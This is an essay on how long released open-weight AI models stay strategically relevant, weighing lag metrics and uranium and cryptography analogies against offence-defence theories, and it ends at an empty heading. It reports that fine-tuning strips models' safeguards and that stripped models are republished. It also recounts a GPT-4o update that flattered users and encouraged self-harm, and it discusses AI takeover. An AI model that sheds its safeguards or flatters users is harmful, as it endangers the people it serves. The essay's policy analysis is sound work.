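# How long released AI model weights keep mattering as the frontier advances

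## What a released model is and four ways it can stop mattering

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chat website or a paid API. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published weights in recent years. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, but newer models overtake them, often within months. Governments that worry about what people might do with published weights therefore need to know how long each release deserves their attention.

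A large language model generates text and code by doing arithmetic on a prompt and billions of numbers called weights. To train the model, a developer runs it over examples, trillions of word fragments for the largest models, and adjusts the weights as it goes. Training is the expensive part, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the finished weights gets the product of that spending and pays only for the computers to run the model. People often call models released this way "open source", though most developers keep back the training code and data.

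### What publication allows and what it rules out

Anyone with a copy of the model can run it privately. This benefits hospitals and banks, which can keep patient and customer data on their own computers. It also means that no outsider sees what anyone does with the model.

The owner can also change the model. Post-training is further training of an already trained model, either by fine-tuning it on new examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Developers do a great deal of post-training before release, and downloaders can do more afterwards at a tiny fraction of the original cost. In March 2023 Stanford researchers fine-tuned a Meta model into a chatbot called Alpaca for under $600. A downloader can also leave the weights alone and improve the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026),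 in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not depend on a better base model, and argue that rules aimed only at the model become less effective as such gains grow. An ageing release can therefore do more this year than last year even if its weights have not changed.

Changing a released model can include removing its safeguards. A closed service typically filters what goes in and out and uses a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the filters, and a modest amount of fine-tuning can undo the refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Most users lack the skill to do this, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026)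 points out that one competent team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download.

People trick closed models into misbehaving too, but the developer of a closed model can do more about it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a host keeps: it can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke an account, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. A developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy. Casper and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August and which people were downloading over 3 million times a month when Casper and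 colleagues wrote.

Copies also spread fast. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms, according to the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7b model without restricting access first, using BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party to send a takedown request to.

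A release is irreversible in the sense that nobody can undo the existence of copies, but access to them can be reduced. The big hosting sites can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to determined ones. Size also matters. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US government's telecommunications agency, observes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands have some effect. Such demands can't stop someone from running a small model on a private machine.

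Permanence is also part of the appeal of open weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists among their benefits that a provider cannot change or retire a model people have built on. A business that chose open weights for this reason has little reason to switch when a better model appears.

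### Frontier, lag and score gap

The frontier is the set of the most capable models publicly known at a given date. Companies sometimes hold back their best systems, so this definition may leave some out. Two numbers measure how far open-weight models trail the frontier. The lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a capability level and the first open-weight model reaching it. The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same date.

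An invented year shows how they behave. The scores come from an imaginary test, and the models are imaginary too.

| Month | Event | Best closed | Best open | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Closed model Alder comes out | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| May | Closed model Birch comes out | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| July | Open-weight model Heron comes out | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| November | Closed model Cedar comes out | 80 | 60 | 20 |

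Alder reached 60 in January and Heron in July, so the lag at level 60 is six months, and no later event will change it. The score gap, however, doubles in November even though Heron has not changed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal web page that tracks the subject, defines the lag as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. yaroslavvb warns that this measures distance at one capability level, and that the best closed model may be much further ahead.

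The lag also depends on whether a tie counts as catching up. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Heron ties with Alder, which remained the best closed model until May, so this method gives a lag of two months on the day of Heron's release. If Heron had to be strictly ahead of Alder, the lag would return to six months. With real models, the same change of rule moves Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 from four months to six.

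AISI treats the lag as time for people who defend computer networks to prepare, using the best closed systems before similar capability becomes available without the safeguards. That is a good reason to measure the lag. But this preparation time ends when Heron is released, and we can't infer from the lag how long Heron will keep mattering after that.

### Four ways to lose importance

Heron can fall in rank. Cedar pushes it further from the top in November, and the following March, eight months after Heron's release, a new open-weight model called Ibis scores 75 and takes Heron's lead among open models. A copy of Heron can still do in April everything it could do in July, and perhaps more if people have post-trained it or built it a better scaffold.

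An equal or better substitute can become available to the same people. A substitute is another model that serves a given actor at least as well for a given purpose. The test is what that actor could no longer do if every copy of Heron vanished. Cedar outranks Heron, but it is no substitute for someone who wants to work unobserved, because its developer can monitor and ban users. Ibis avoids this problem but needs a rack of server processors, so in March it replaces Heron for a company that owns one. A person with a single desktop machine has to wait until September, fourteen months after Heron's release, when a small open-weight model matches Heron.

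This is close to what policy writers call marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Tse and colleagues reason that a release adds little if its capabilities are already easy to get elsewhere, so a model can have a substitute from its first day and never matter much in this sense. NTIA uses marginal risk as its standard but still says that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk over successive releases can add up to a large one. When Ibis arrives, Heron stops making a difference to the company with the servers, but the company can still do any harm it could do with Heron.

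A released model can stop mattering because people stop using it. Suppose Heron's regular users fall to half their peak after twenty months, and a quarter remain after five years, mostly businesses that built it into a product and see no reason to rebuild. Such figures would be hard to check for a real model because private copies don't send usage data to anyone. Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking real-world use among the field's basic problems. Disuse is the easiest of these losses to undo, since the file is still on a disk somewhere and someone can run it again.

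Finally, defences can make what Heron does harmless. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes changing what AI systems can do from adapting society to what they can do, and compares this to the difference between cutting carbon emissions and building for a warmer climate. Suppose Heron is good at finding a type of flaw that 80% of web servers have when Heron is released. Operators install a fix, and a year later the share is 40%. It then slowly falls to 10% and stays there, because some equipment never receives updates. Heron can also write persuasive fraudulent letters, which nobody has a fix for.

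Of the four, only adaptation deals with the harm itself, and it is the least certain to happen. Bengio and colleagues give examples of what it might involve, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, multi-factor logins and offline backups, but find little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-related harm. Tse and colleagues argue that release decisions should therefore take account of society's resilience at the time, because it can determine whether the same capability poses an acceptable risk. If a society let its defences lapse, an old model could presumably become dangerous again.

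Heron lost its lead among open models after eight months and its value to the desktop user after fourteen. After five years it still has a quarter of its peak users, and its skill at fraud may never become harmless. These changes can happen in a different order. If every server had received the fix in Heron's second week, the danger it addressed would have ended while Heron still led the open models.

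### Strategic half-life

The phrase "strategic half-life" suggests a single number for all this. It borrows from radioactive decay, where the amount N left after time t is

N(t) = N(0) × (1/2)^(t/h)

and h, the half-life, is a constant for each isotope. A gram and a tonne both lose half their atoms in time h, then half of the remainder in the next h, whoever owns the material and whenever the clock starts.

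A released model has no such constant. Strategic half-life here means the time a stated measure of a release's importance takes to fall by half, so it is undefined until someone specifies the measure and, often, the actor. If the measure is what an actor would lose if Heron vanished, the half-life is eight months for the company with servers and fourteen months for the desktop user. In both cases importance drops to zero in one step. If the measure is regular use, the half-life has to be counted from peak use, since a model has hardly any users on the day it comes out. The first halving takes twenty months. Exponential decay at that rate would leave an eighth of the users after five years, but Heron still has a quarter. The share of vulnerable servers halves in a year and eventually stops falling. The fraudulent letters have no half-life, because the measure never falls by half.

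The phrase can still be useful, but a claim that old weights have a half-life of some number of months is incomplete unless it specifies a measure and, usually, an actor.

For real models, we still need to ask how long a release keeps mattering, by which measure and to whom. We also need to ask whether a release that trails the frontier is comparable to low-enriched uranium. Such uranium is less than 20% uranium-235, compared with about 90% for weapons-grade material, and must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb.

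## How uranium enrichment works and what the comparison claims

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element with slightly different masses. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238 (U-238). The other 0.7% is uranium-235 (U-235), whose atoms split easily when a neutron hits them, giving off energy and two or three more neutrons that can split other atoms. Reactors and uranium bombs both run on this chain reaction. Most reactors need a higher share of U-235 than natural uranium contains, and bombs need a much higher one. Enrichment plants raise the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. The heavier U-238 drifts outwards, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in U-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas so little that a plant links hundreds or thousands of them together.

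The line between low- and high-enriched uranium is at 20% U-235. Fuel for ordinary power stations is 3 to 5%. Weapons-grade commonly means above 90%, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but a bomb can work with less. According to the physicist John Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the 440 kg of 60% uranium that Iran reportedly held before the US strikes of June 2025 could be used in a bomb without further enrichment. If it replaced the same mass of 93% uranium in a simple weapon designed for that material, the yield would be about a quarter as large, still enough for massive devastation.

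U-235 is radioactive, but its half-life is about 700 million years, so only roughly one atom in ten million decays over a century. Enriched uranium from the 1950s is therefore as usable now as it was then, and a government that wants to get rid of it has to dilute it or burn it in a reactor. For this reason, the comparison with uranium fits poorly with the idea of a strategic half-life, which suggests that old weights fade in importance, while enriched uranium stays as it is until somebody alters it.

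### Where the 20% line came from

The 20% line reflects both physics and a decision by officials. *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, 2024) explains that uranium enriched to 3 to 5% can't sustain an explosive chain reaction. Above about 6% it can, but a weapon would need a prohibitively large mass. The required mass falls as enrichment rises, with no sudden change at 20%.

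In 1954 the United States was preparing to export research reactors and had to decide what fuel to send with them. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2025) recounts the advice that the US Atomic Energy Commission received. The advice was that uranium enriched to 10% was unsuitable for any practical weapon, and that uranium between 10% and 20% was acceptable as long as no country held more than a set amount, which fell from 100 kg at 10% to 31 kg at 20%. Officials later dropped the quantity limit but kept the enrichment limit.

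Kemp and colleagues think this was a mistake. They estimate that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon if someone had enough of it, and they want a limit of 10 to 12% for power reactor fuel. Cosgrove and Read find the argument unconvincing in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* (2024), and say the limit should be set by weighing proliferation risk against the usefulness of the fuel. The American Nuclear Society (2024) also objected, in an open letter to the journal that published the article. In January 2025 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons said it was finalising plans to commission an independent study.

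Uranium does not provide a clean line that AI regulation could copy. Physics determines how a given lump of uranium behaves, but regulators still have to judge how large and awkward a bomb must be before it stops counting as practical.

### How much of the work is already done

The standard measure of enrichment effort is the separative work unit (SWU). It rests on a "value function" V, which assigns a number to a mixture in which a fraction x is U-235:

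V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture and grows as the mixture gets purer in either direction. Grasso (2007), in *Nuclear Fuel Enrichment Basilar Concepts*, writes the function with both factors reversed in sign, which gives the same values. To make P kilograms of product, a plant takes in F kilograms of feed and discards T kilograms of depleted uranium, called tails. The work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

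SWU = P × V(x of product) + T × V(x of tails) − F × V(x of feed)

All the U-235 that goes in must come out, so F = P × (x of product − x of tails) / (x of feed − x of tails), and T = F − P.

Producing 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium (0.711%), with tails of 0.3%, takes 0.897 / 0.00411 = 218.2 kg of feed and leaves 217.2 kg of tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each mass by its V, with unrounded inputs, and subtracting the feed term from the other two gives 1.76 + 1,253.80 − 1,062.62, or about 193 SWU. The same calculation with richer feed gives a much smaller result.

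| Feed | Feed needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work still to do | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 218 kg | 193 SWU | none |
| Reactor fuel, 4.5% | 21.4 kg | 60 SWU | 69% |
| Uranium at 20% | 4.6 kg | 18 SWU | 90% |

Holdren gets similar results for slightly purer material, with a kilogram at 93% taking 202 SWU from natural uranium and 58 SWU from feed already at 5%. The WISE Uranium Project's *Uranium Downblending* gives about 200,000 SWU for a tonne at 93%.

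Most of the effort comes early because enrichment consists largely of removing U-238. In the example, the plant starts with 218 kg of natural uranium and discards 197 kg to reach 4.5%. Going from there to 90% means discarding only another 20 kg. Reactor fuel can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, but producing it takes more than two-thirds of the work needed to make bomb material.

The remaining work still takes centrifuges. A modern commercial centrifuge delivers about 50 SWU a year, by Holdren's figures, and an implosion bomb needs about 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium. Producing that much in a year would take about 96 centrifuges starting from natural uranium, 30 starting from uranium enriched to 4.5%, and 9 starting from uranium enriched to 20%. Few countries have the centrifuges, and without them a stock of reactor fuel doesn't make a bomb any easier to build.

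### Who compares AI with fissile material

Most people who make this comparison apply it to computer chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, starts from the point that the same types of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and how they are arranged. Similarly, developers can use the same chips to train a model for social benefit or for crime. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) devotes an appendix to the analogy. Making chips corresponds to mining uranium, and training corresponds to enrichment. Models below some level of capability correspond to low-enriched uranium, and models above it to high-enriched uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the same scheme to argue for an international AI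 agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

The appendix makes a claim very close to the idea that a lagging model resembles low-enriched uranium, but it also warns that nuclear proliferation has "no obvious parallels" to the release of model weights. Leaked bomb designs have often been insufficient because the recipients still lacked the material to build a bomb. Published weights let someone with moderate skill in machine learning skip the expensive training, as if an enrichment plant's output were free to anyone who wanted it.

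*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) avoids this problem by proposing to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium and weights like the recipe for a biological weapon, which people can exploit indefinitely once it is public. NPSGlobal's *The Blind Spot in AI Governance* makes the comparison directly, calling weights the "fissile core" of AI.

Other writers think the nuclear comparison is misleading. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is not itself a weapon and that access to AI is much harder to restrict than access to uranium and plutonium. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that bombs and large models both need scarce physical inputs, but says that nuclear technology has a sharp line between civil and military use and AI has none. The nuclear line looks less sharp in IPFM's history, which reports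 that during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union sent research reactors fuelled with weapons-grade uranium to about forty countries that had no nuclear weapons.

### Three claims in one comparison

Someone who compares a released model that lags the frontier to low-enriched uranium might mean that the model isn't capable enough for some dangerous use, that modest further work would make it capable enough, or that governments can safely control it less strictly than the best models. Low-enriched uranium has all three properties, but a released model could have any one without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

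To show that a release falls below a threshold of dangerous use, testers first have to name the use and the people they are worried about, and decide what level of performance would make a practical difference to those people. Then they have to run the model as a determined misuser would, with the refusals removed and a good scaffold, and find that it falls short of that level. A low rank among current models can't replace this test, because something well behind the state of the art can still be dangerous, as Iran's 60% uranium was. Even a good test gives weaker assurance than physics does, because a failed attempt might only mean that the testers didn't find the right method, whereas no method can make a bomb out of 4% uranium without enriching it.

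Whether the further work is modest depends on its share of the total. For reactor fuel, that share is 60 SWU out of 193. For a model, it would be the cost of raising the release to the dangerous level, divided by the cost of reaching that level from scratch. Customising released weights is already cheap compared with training a new model, and NTIA expects the difference to keep growing, but this doesn't show that the share is small, because much cheap customisation adds no capability. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites researchers who spent $200 and used a single processor to strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which made the model willing to share knowledge it already had. A better test of the uranium claim is whether further work can make a model succeed at a dangerous task that it previously failed with its safeguards off.

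We also have no reason to assume that most of the effort in AI comes early, as it does with uranium. The value function implies that making reactor fuel takes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, but nobody has a similar formula for models. The last improvement needed to reach a dangerous threshold might take a week of fine-tuning, or it might require training a much larger model from scratch, in which case the released weights contribute little. Centrifuges can also further enrich uranium of any grade, while a small model might have a limit that more training can't raise.

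The argument for lighter control depends on what that control involves. The IAEA still counts low-enriched uranium. It treats 25 kg of U-235 in high-enriched uranium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the figure for low-enriched uranium as 75 kg of U-235, which is more than a tonne and a half of material at 4.5% enrichment. US security rules also depend on enrichment and quantity. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, classes 10 kg or more of U-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% as of "moderate strategic significance". Kemp and colleagues explain that guards of such material aim to detect theft early, while the strictest category requires them to prevent it.

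These rules work because inspectors can find out who has uranium and because the machines for enriching it further are scarce and closely watched. But once a model's weights are published, inspectors can't find out who has them, and an ordinary rented server may be enough for the remaining work. Before release, a government could still apply lighter controls, such as requiring less testing for a model well behind the frontier. To justify that, it would need evidence that the remaining work is expensive, that outsiders could notice and stop it, or that the harm would be tolerable given the benefits.

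The easier a released model is to improve, the weaker the case for regulating it lightly. Governments avoid this problem with uranium by guarding the enrichment plants. Arguments that use the comparison to support relaxed rules for older models tend to depend on a similar safeguard, which mostly doesn't exist for AI.

### Where uranium and weights part ways

Enriching uranium to 93% in one country doesn't change how explosive another country's reactor fuel is. Some AI thresholds might be fixed in the same way. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen could presumably still do so after better models appeared. In other cases, the danger depends on which models other people have. For example, the threshold for dangerous hacking can rise as defenders use better models to find and fix flaws.

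Thresholds can also fall as people get better at using the same uranium. Kemp and colleagues point out that information and software for designing nuclear weapons have spread around the world, which makes it more important to control material that experts used to regard as marginal. Similarly, a better scaffold can get more out of an old AI model.

A bigger difference is that model weights can be copied. In the worked example, making 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium uses up 21 kg of reactor fuel, and the next kilogram needs another 21 kg and another 60 SWU. A team that fine-tunes a released model still has the original, and by republishing the result it can do the remaining work for all users, just as it can when it strips a model's safeguards. How close a release is to dangerous use therefore depends more on what the most capable people willing to share their work could do with it than on the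 average downloader's skill and budget.

Inspectors can get most of the information they need to judge uranium's danger from its enrichment and quantity. AI has no comparable measure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concedes that a capable model has a much wider range of possible uses than enriched uranium does. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of AI, objects that rules based on the amount of computation used in training wrongly treat that amount as a measure of what a model can do. For example, AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was superhuman at that task even though its training took about a hundredth of the computation that GPT-4's did. A general model can also be past the threshold for writing fraudulent letters but well short of the one for designing a pathogen, so calling a model "low-enriched"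 only makes sense in relation to a specific task.

### Cryptography as the parallel

Opponents of controls on open weights often prefer a comparison with cryptography. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released an encryption program called PGP for free, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal authorities investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Meanwhile, software companies sold weakened versions of their products to foreign customers. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

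Encryption software resembles model weights in several ways that uranium does not. It is information, anyone can copy it, and most of its users are law-abiding. Its strength also depends on other people's computing power, because an encrypted message is safe only until someone can try every possible key. In 1998 a machine costing less than $250,000 took under three days to break a message encrypted with the US government's 1977 standard. The standard had not changed, but computers had become much faster. Governments similarly had to keep raising export thresholds for computers as ordinary machines improved.

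Cryptography also suggests that a technology can cause trouble long after experts have given up on it. In 2015, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the deliberately weak keys of the 1990s, fifteen years after the rules that produced those keys had gone. Attackers could use the keys to break into supposedly secure connections.

The comparison between model weights and encryption software fails because they differ in the kind of harm they can do and in what they cost to reproduce. Encryption mainly protects its user, while a model can help someone attack others. A competent programmer could also write an encryption program from a published description of the method, so export controls kept very little from a determined foreigner. A published description of a leading AI model doesn't let anyone reproduce its weights without paying for the training. Weights are closer to enriched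 uranium in this respect, because they are expensive to make and withholding them denies people a capability they can't easily get elsewhere, at least until another developer publishes a model that is just as good.

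## Theories of harm: relative rank, absolute capability and time to a substitute

People who disagree about how long old weights matter often disagree about how AI causes harm. Hackers compete with the people who defend networks, so an old model should be worth less to a hacker once defenders have a better one. A model that helps someone make a pathogen that no vaccine can stop could be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, because the harm doesn't depend on having a better model than the defenders. Another approach is to ask how soon the same people would have got the same capability elsewhere. Estimates of how long a release matters can range from short to very long depending on which view is used.

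### Contests, where rank matters

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study how it changes as both sides invest more. They describe a contest with a function that takes the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D and gives the attacker's expected success. One of their examples is the search for zero days, which are software flaws that attackers know about and developers don't. If a system has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the attacker can expect to end up with

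S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

zero days. The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. The formula assumes that the two sides search independently and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. It also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and defenders find more of them as AI models improve. Some attackers keep using an old open-weight model that finds 50 of the flaws, while others upgrade as fast as the defenders do.

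| Flaws the defender finds | Zero days for attackers stuck at 50 | Zero days for attackers who keep pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90 | 5 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The attackers who are stuck at 50 illustrate the case for rank. Their model finds as many flaws as before, but defenders have already closed more of them, so its value falls from 45 zero days to none without any change in the weights. The attackers who keep pace illustrate Garfinkel and Dafoe's own result. When both sides improve together, attackers gain at first because each side finds flaws that the other misses. Later they lose because few flaws remain that the defender hasn't found.

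Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern from a model of a ground invasion. When both armies are small, the attacker can mass its troops at a thinly held point and break through, but when both are large enough, the defender can hold the whole line. Rivalry between states might also depend on rank for a simpler reason. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observe in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a small lead can bring outsized rewards where one side's gain is the other's loss. Their examples are court cases and financial trading, where a slightly faster trader can take the whole profit. A government or company in such a contest gains little from a year-old model if its rival has a current one.

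The blogger Scott Alexander applies similar reasoning to AI takeover in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones and says this lead has been stable for several years. If the closed models were aligned, meaning that they reliably did what people intended, they would have six months to warn people and prepare before a dangerous open-weight model appeared, and they would still be ahead of it when it did. Alexander therefore expects the offence-defence balance to favour humanity in that case. His argument depends on aligned closed models, and he says that nobody currently knows how to align AI. It also covers only takeover, and he addresses human misuse separately.

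An old model's lower rank protects only the people who use the better models. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations with outdated security, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if companies invest in defence. In the example above, a small business that never finds more than 10 flaws leaves 45 open to the old model, however good the best defensive tools become. The danger to that business depends on the old model's absolute capability, because the business's own defences aren't improving.

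Defenders have other disadvantages. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that an attacker needs one successful exploit while a defender has to guard every way in. Current AI tools are also too unreliable for defenders to trust fully in the systems attackers are most likely to target. Zhang cites an early expert poll suggesting that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe find that defenders do better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws, which they think might happen more often as highly optimised tools replace improvised searching.

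Some contests may never reach a stage where defenders have closed every gap. For missiles fired at a ship, Garfinkel and Dafoe use the formula

S = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its target and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits. If P is one half and Q is 1, then 10 missiles against 20 interceptors score 2.5 hits on average, and doubling both numbers doubles the hits to 5. If the attacker stays at 10 missiles while the defender goes to 40 interceptors, the average falls to 0.6. The defender gains from being ahead even here, but can't get the number to zero, and a single hit might sink the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

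Whether defence is winning also depends on which outcome is measured. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of the balance, including how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are, and casts doubt on how useful it is to ask which side the balance favours. An old model might stop working against banks and still cause more total damage each year if more people start using it against small firms.

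### Acts that better models don't prevent

The argument for absolute capability is that a model's ability to help with a fixed task doesn't decline when better models appear. Suppose a released model can guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen. If defences against that pathogen don't improve, an attempt is as likely to succeed when the model ranks hundredth in the world as when it ranked first.

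A constant danger also accumulates. If the chance that somebody uses the model to cause a catastrophe is 1% a year (an invented figure), it is nearly 10% over ten years and 18% over twenty. The release's importance, measured as danger per year, doesn't decline and so has no half-life.

Biology is the usual example of a field where better models may not help defenders much. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is thin support for such an important claim, but the claim is plausible because people still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine even if a model designs it quickly.

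Pilz and colleagues also explain how dangerous capabilities spread while the leading developers stay ahead. They write the performance p of a model as a function of the money i that its developer spends on computing:

p = f(i)

The function rises over time because chips get cheaper and researchers find training methods that need less computation. One result is the access effect, which is that any given level of performance gets cheaper to reach. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The other is the performance effect, which is that any given budget buys a better model. Large developers therefore reach a dangerous capability first, followed by smaller companies and eventually individuals, by which time the large developers have more capable models.

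The performance effect supports the relative-rank theory, because it means that defenders who work with a leading developer can expect to have better models than most attackers. The access effect bears on the absolute-capability theory, because it means that a capability that is dangerous in absolute terms will spread whether or not anyone publishes weights. Publication gives everyone the capability sooner, so the harm a release adds is the harm people do with it during the years before they could have trained or obtained an equivalent model.

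The leaders' advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program would add little. If explaining a laboratory procedure has a similar ceiling, the newest model might explain it only slightly better than an old release. Pilz and colleagues think that large developers could still use their greater computing power to run many more copies of a model for defence. Running more copies should help with searching code for flaws, but it is less clear how it would help someone already infected.

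The weak point in the argument from absolute capability is its assumption that defences don't change, when they can improve even without better AI. Pilz and colleagues mention controls on laboratory equipment and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, either of which could stop someone who has all the necessary knowledge and a model to explain it. An old release could therefore become much less dangerous even if the frontier didn't advance. Frontier progress makes an old model safer only to the extent that somebody uses that progress to improve defences, so the release could also remain just as dangerous while the frontier advanced quickly.

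### Adaptation buffers

An adaptation buffer is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. The term comes from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) by Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. She was responding to people who think governments must stop advanced AI from spreading because they fear it will help terrorists attack infrastructure or make new bioweapons. She considers it more realistic, and less authoritarian, to expect dangerous capabilities to spread and to use the time beforehand well. Pilz and colleagues had earlier called the same interval a "critical period" and recommended that developers tell governments about dangerous capabilities early in it.

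Nonproliferation takes great effort even when it works. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The Institute considers those rules at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

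*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes what people could do with a buffer. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. This definition holds fixed what AI can do and how many people have it, which is roughly a government's position after a release, when it can do little about either. The paper also argues that controlling which systems get built and who has them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

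A buffer ends on the day of the release, but how people used it affects how long the release stays dangerous. Suppose a closed model with a new ability to find a certain kind of software flaw appears in January. A software company uses it to find a flaw in its own product and ships a fix in March. An open-weight model with the same ability comes out in July, so all of the company's customers have had a six-month buffer. A bank that installed the fix in April no longer has the flaw by then, but a hospital that installs it the following March is exposed for eight months, and a firm that never installs it stays exposed indefinitely.

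Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates models, and Clem Delangue, who heads the model-hosting company Hugging Face, disagree about whether defenders can keep up with attackers. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Delangue says that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used an open-weight model to help defend itself during an attack in July 2026. Papadatos thinks Delangue overstates the case, because a ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Papadatos concludes that companies should not publish models with dangerous capabilities.

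Delangue and Papadatos may both be right about the defenders they have in mind. A large technology company can put a new defence on all its machines, and a cloud provider can do so for thousands of customers. A hospital may run equipment that it can't update without a supplier's help or can't switch off for long. Delangue is describing how far a defence can spread once it exists, while Papadatos is describing how long that takes. The slow defenders matter more for an ageing release because they are still vulnerable to it.

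Alexander is less worried about misuse because he expects governments to respond to early attacks, rather than defenders to prepare for them. He thinks governments rarely act before a disaster but act forcefully after one. He reasons that AI would make bioterrorism twice as effective before it made it a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack would probably be small and would frighten governments into banning whatever had made it possible. He accepts that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a large attack might become possible before a small one happened, but he thinks AI-enabled hacking alone would be enough to alarm people.

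The argument for waiting for a warning before restricting releases works better for closed models than for published ones. A ban that follows an attack can stop new releases, but it doesn't delete the copies people already have. Society would still have to live with the most dangerous model published before the warning. Whether that is tolerable depends on the model's absolute capability and on how quickly defences improve.

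### What a release adds to what is already there

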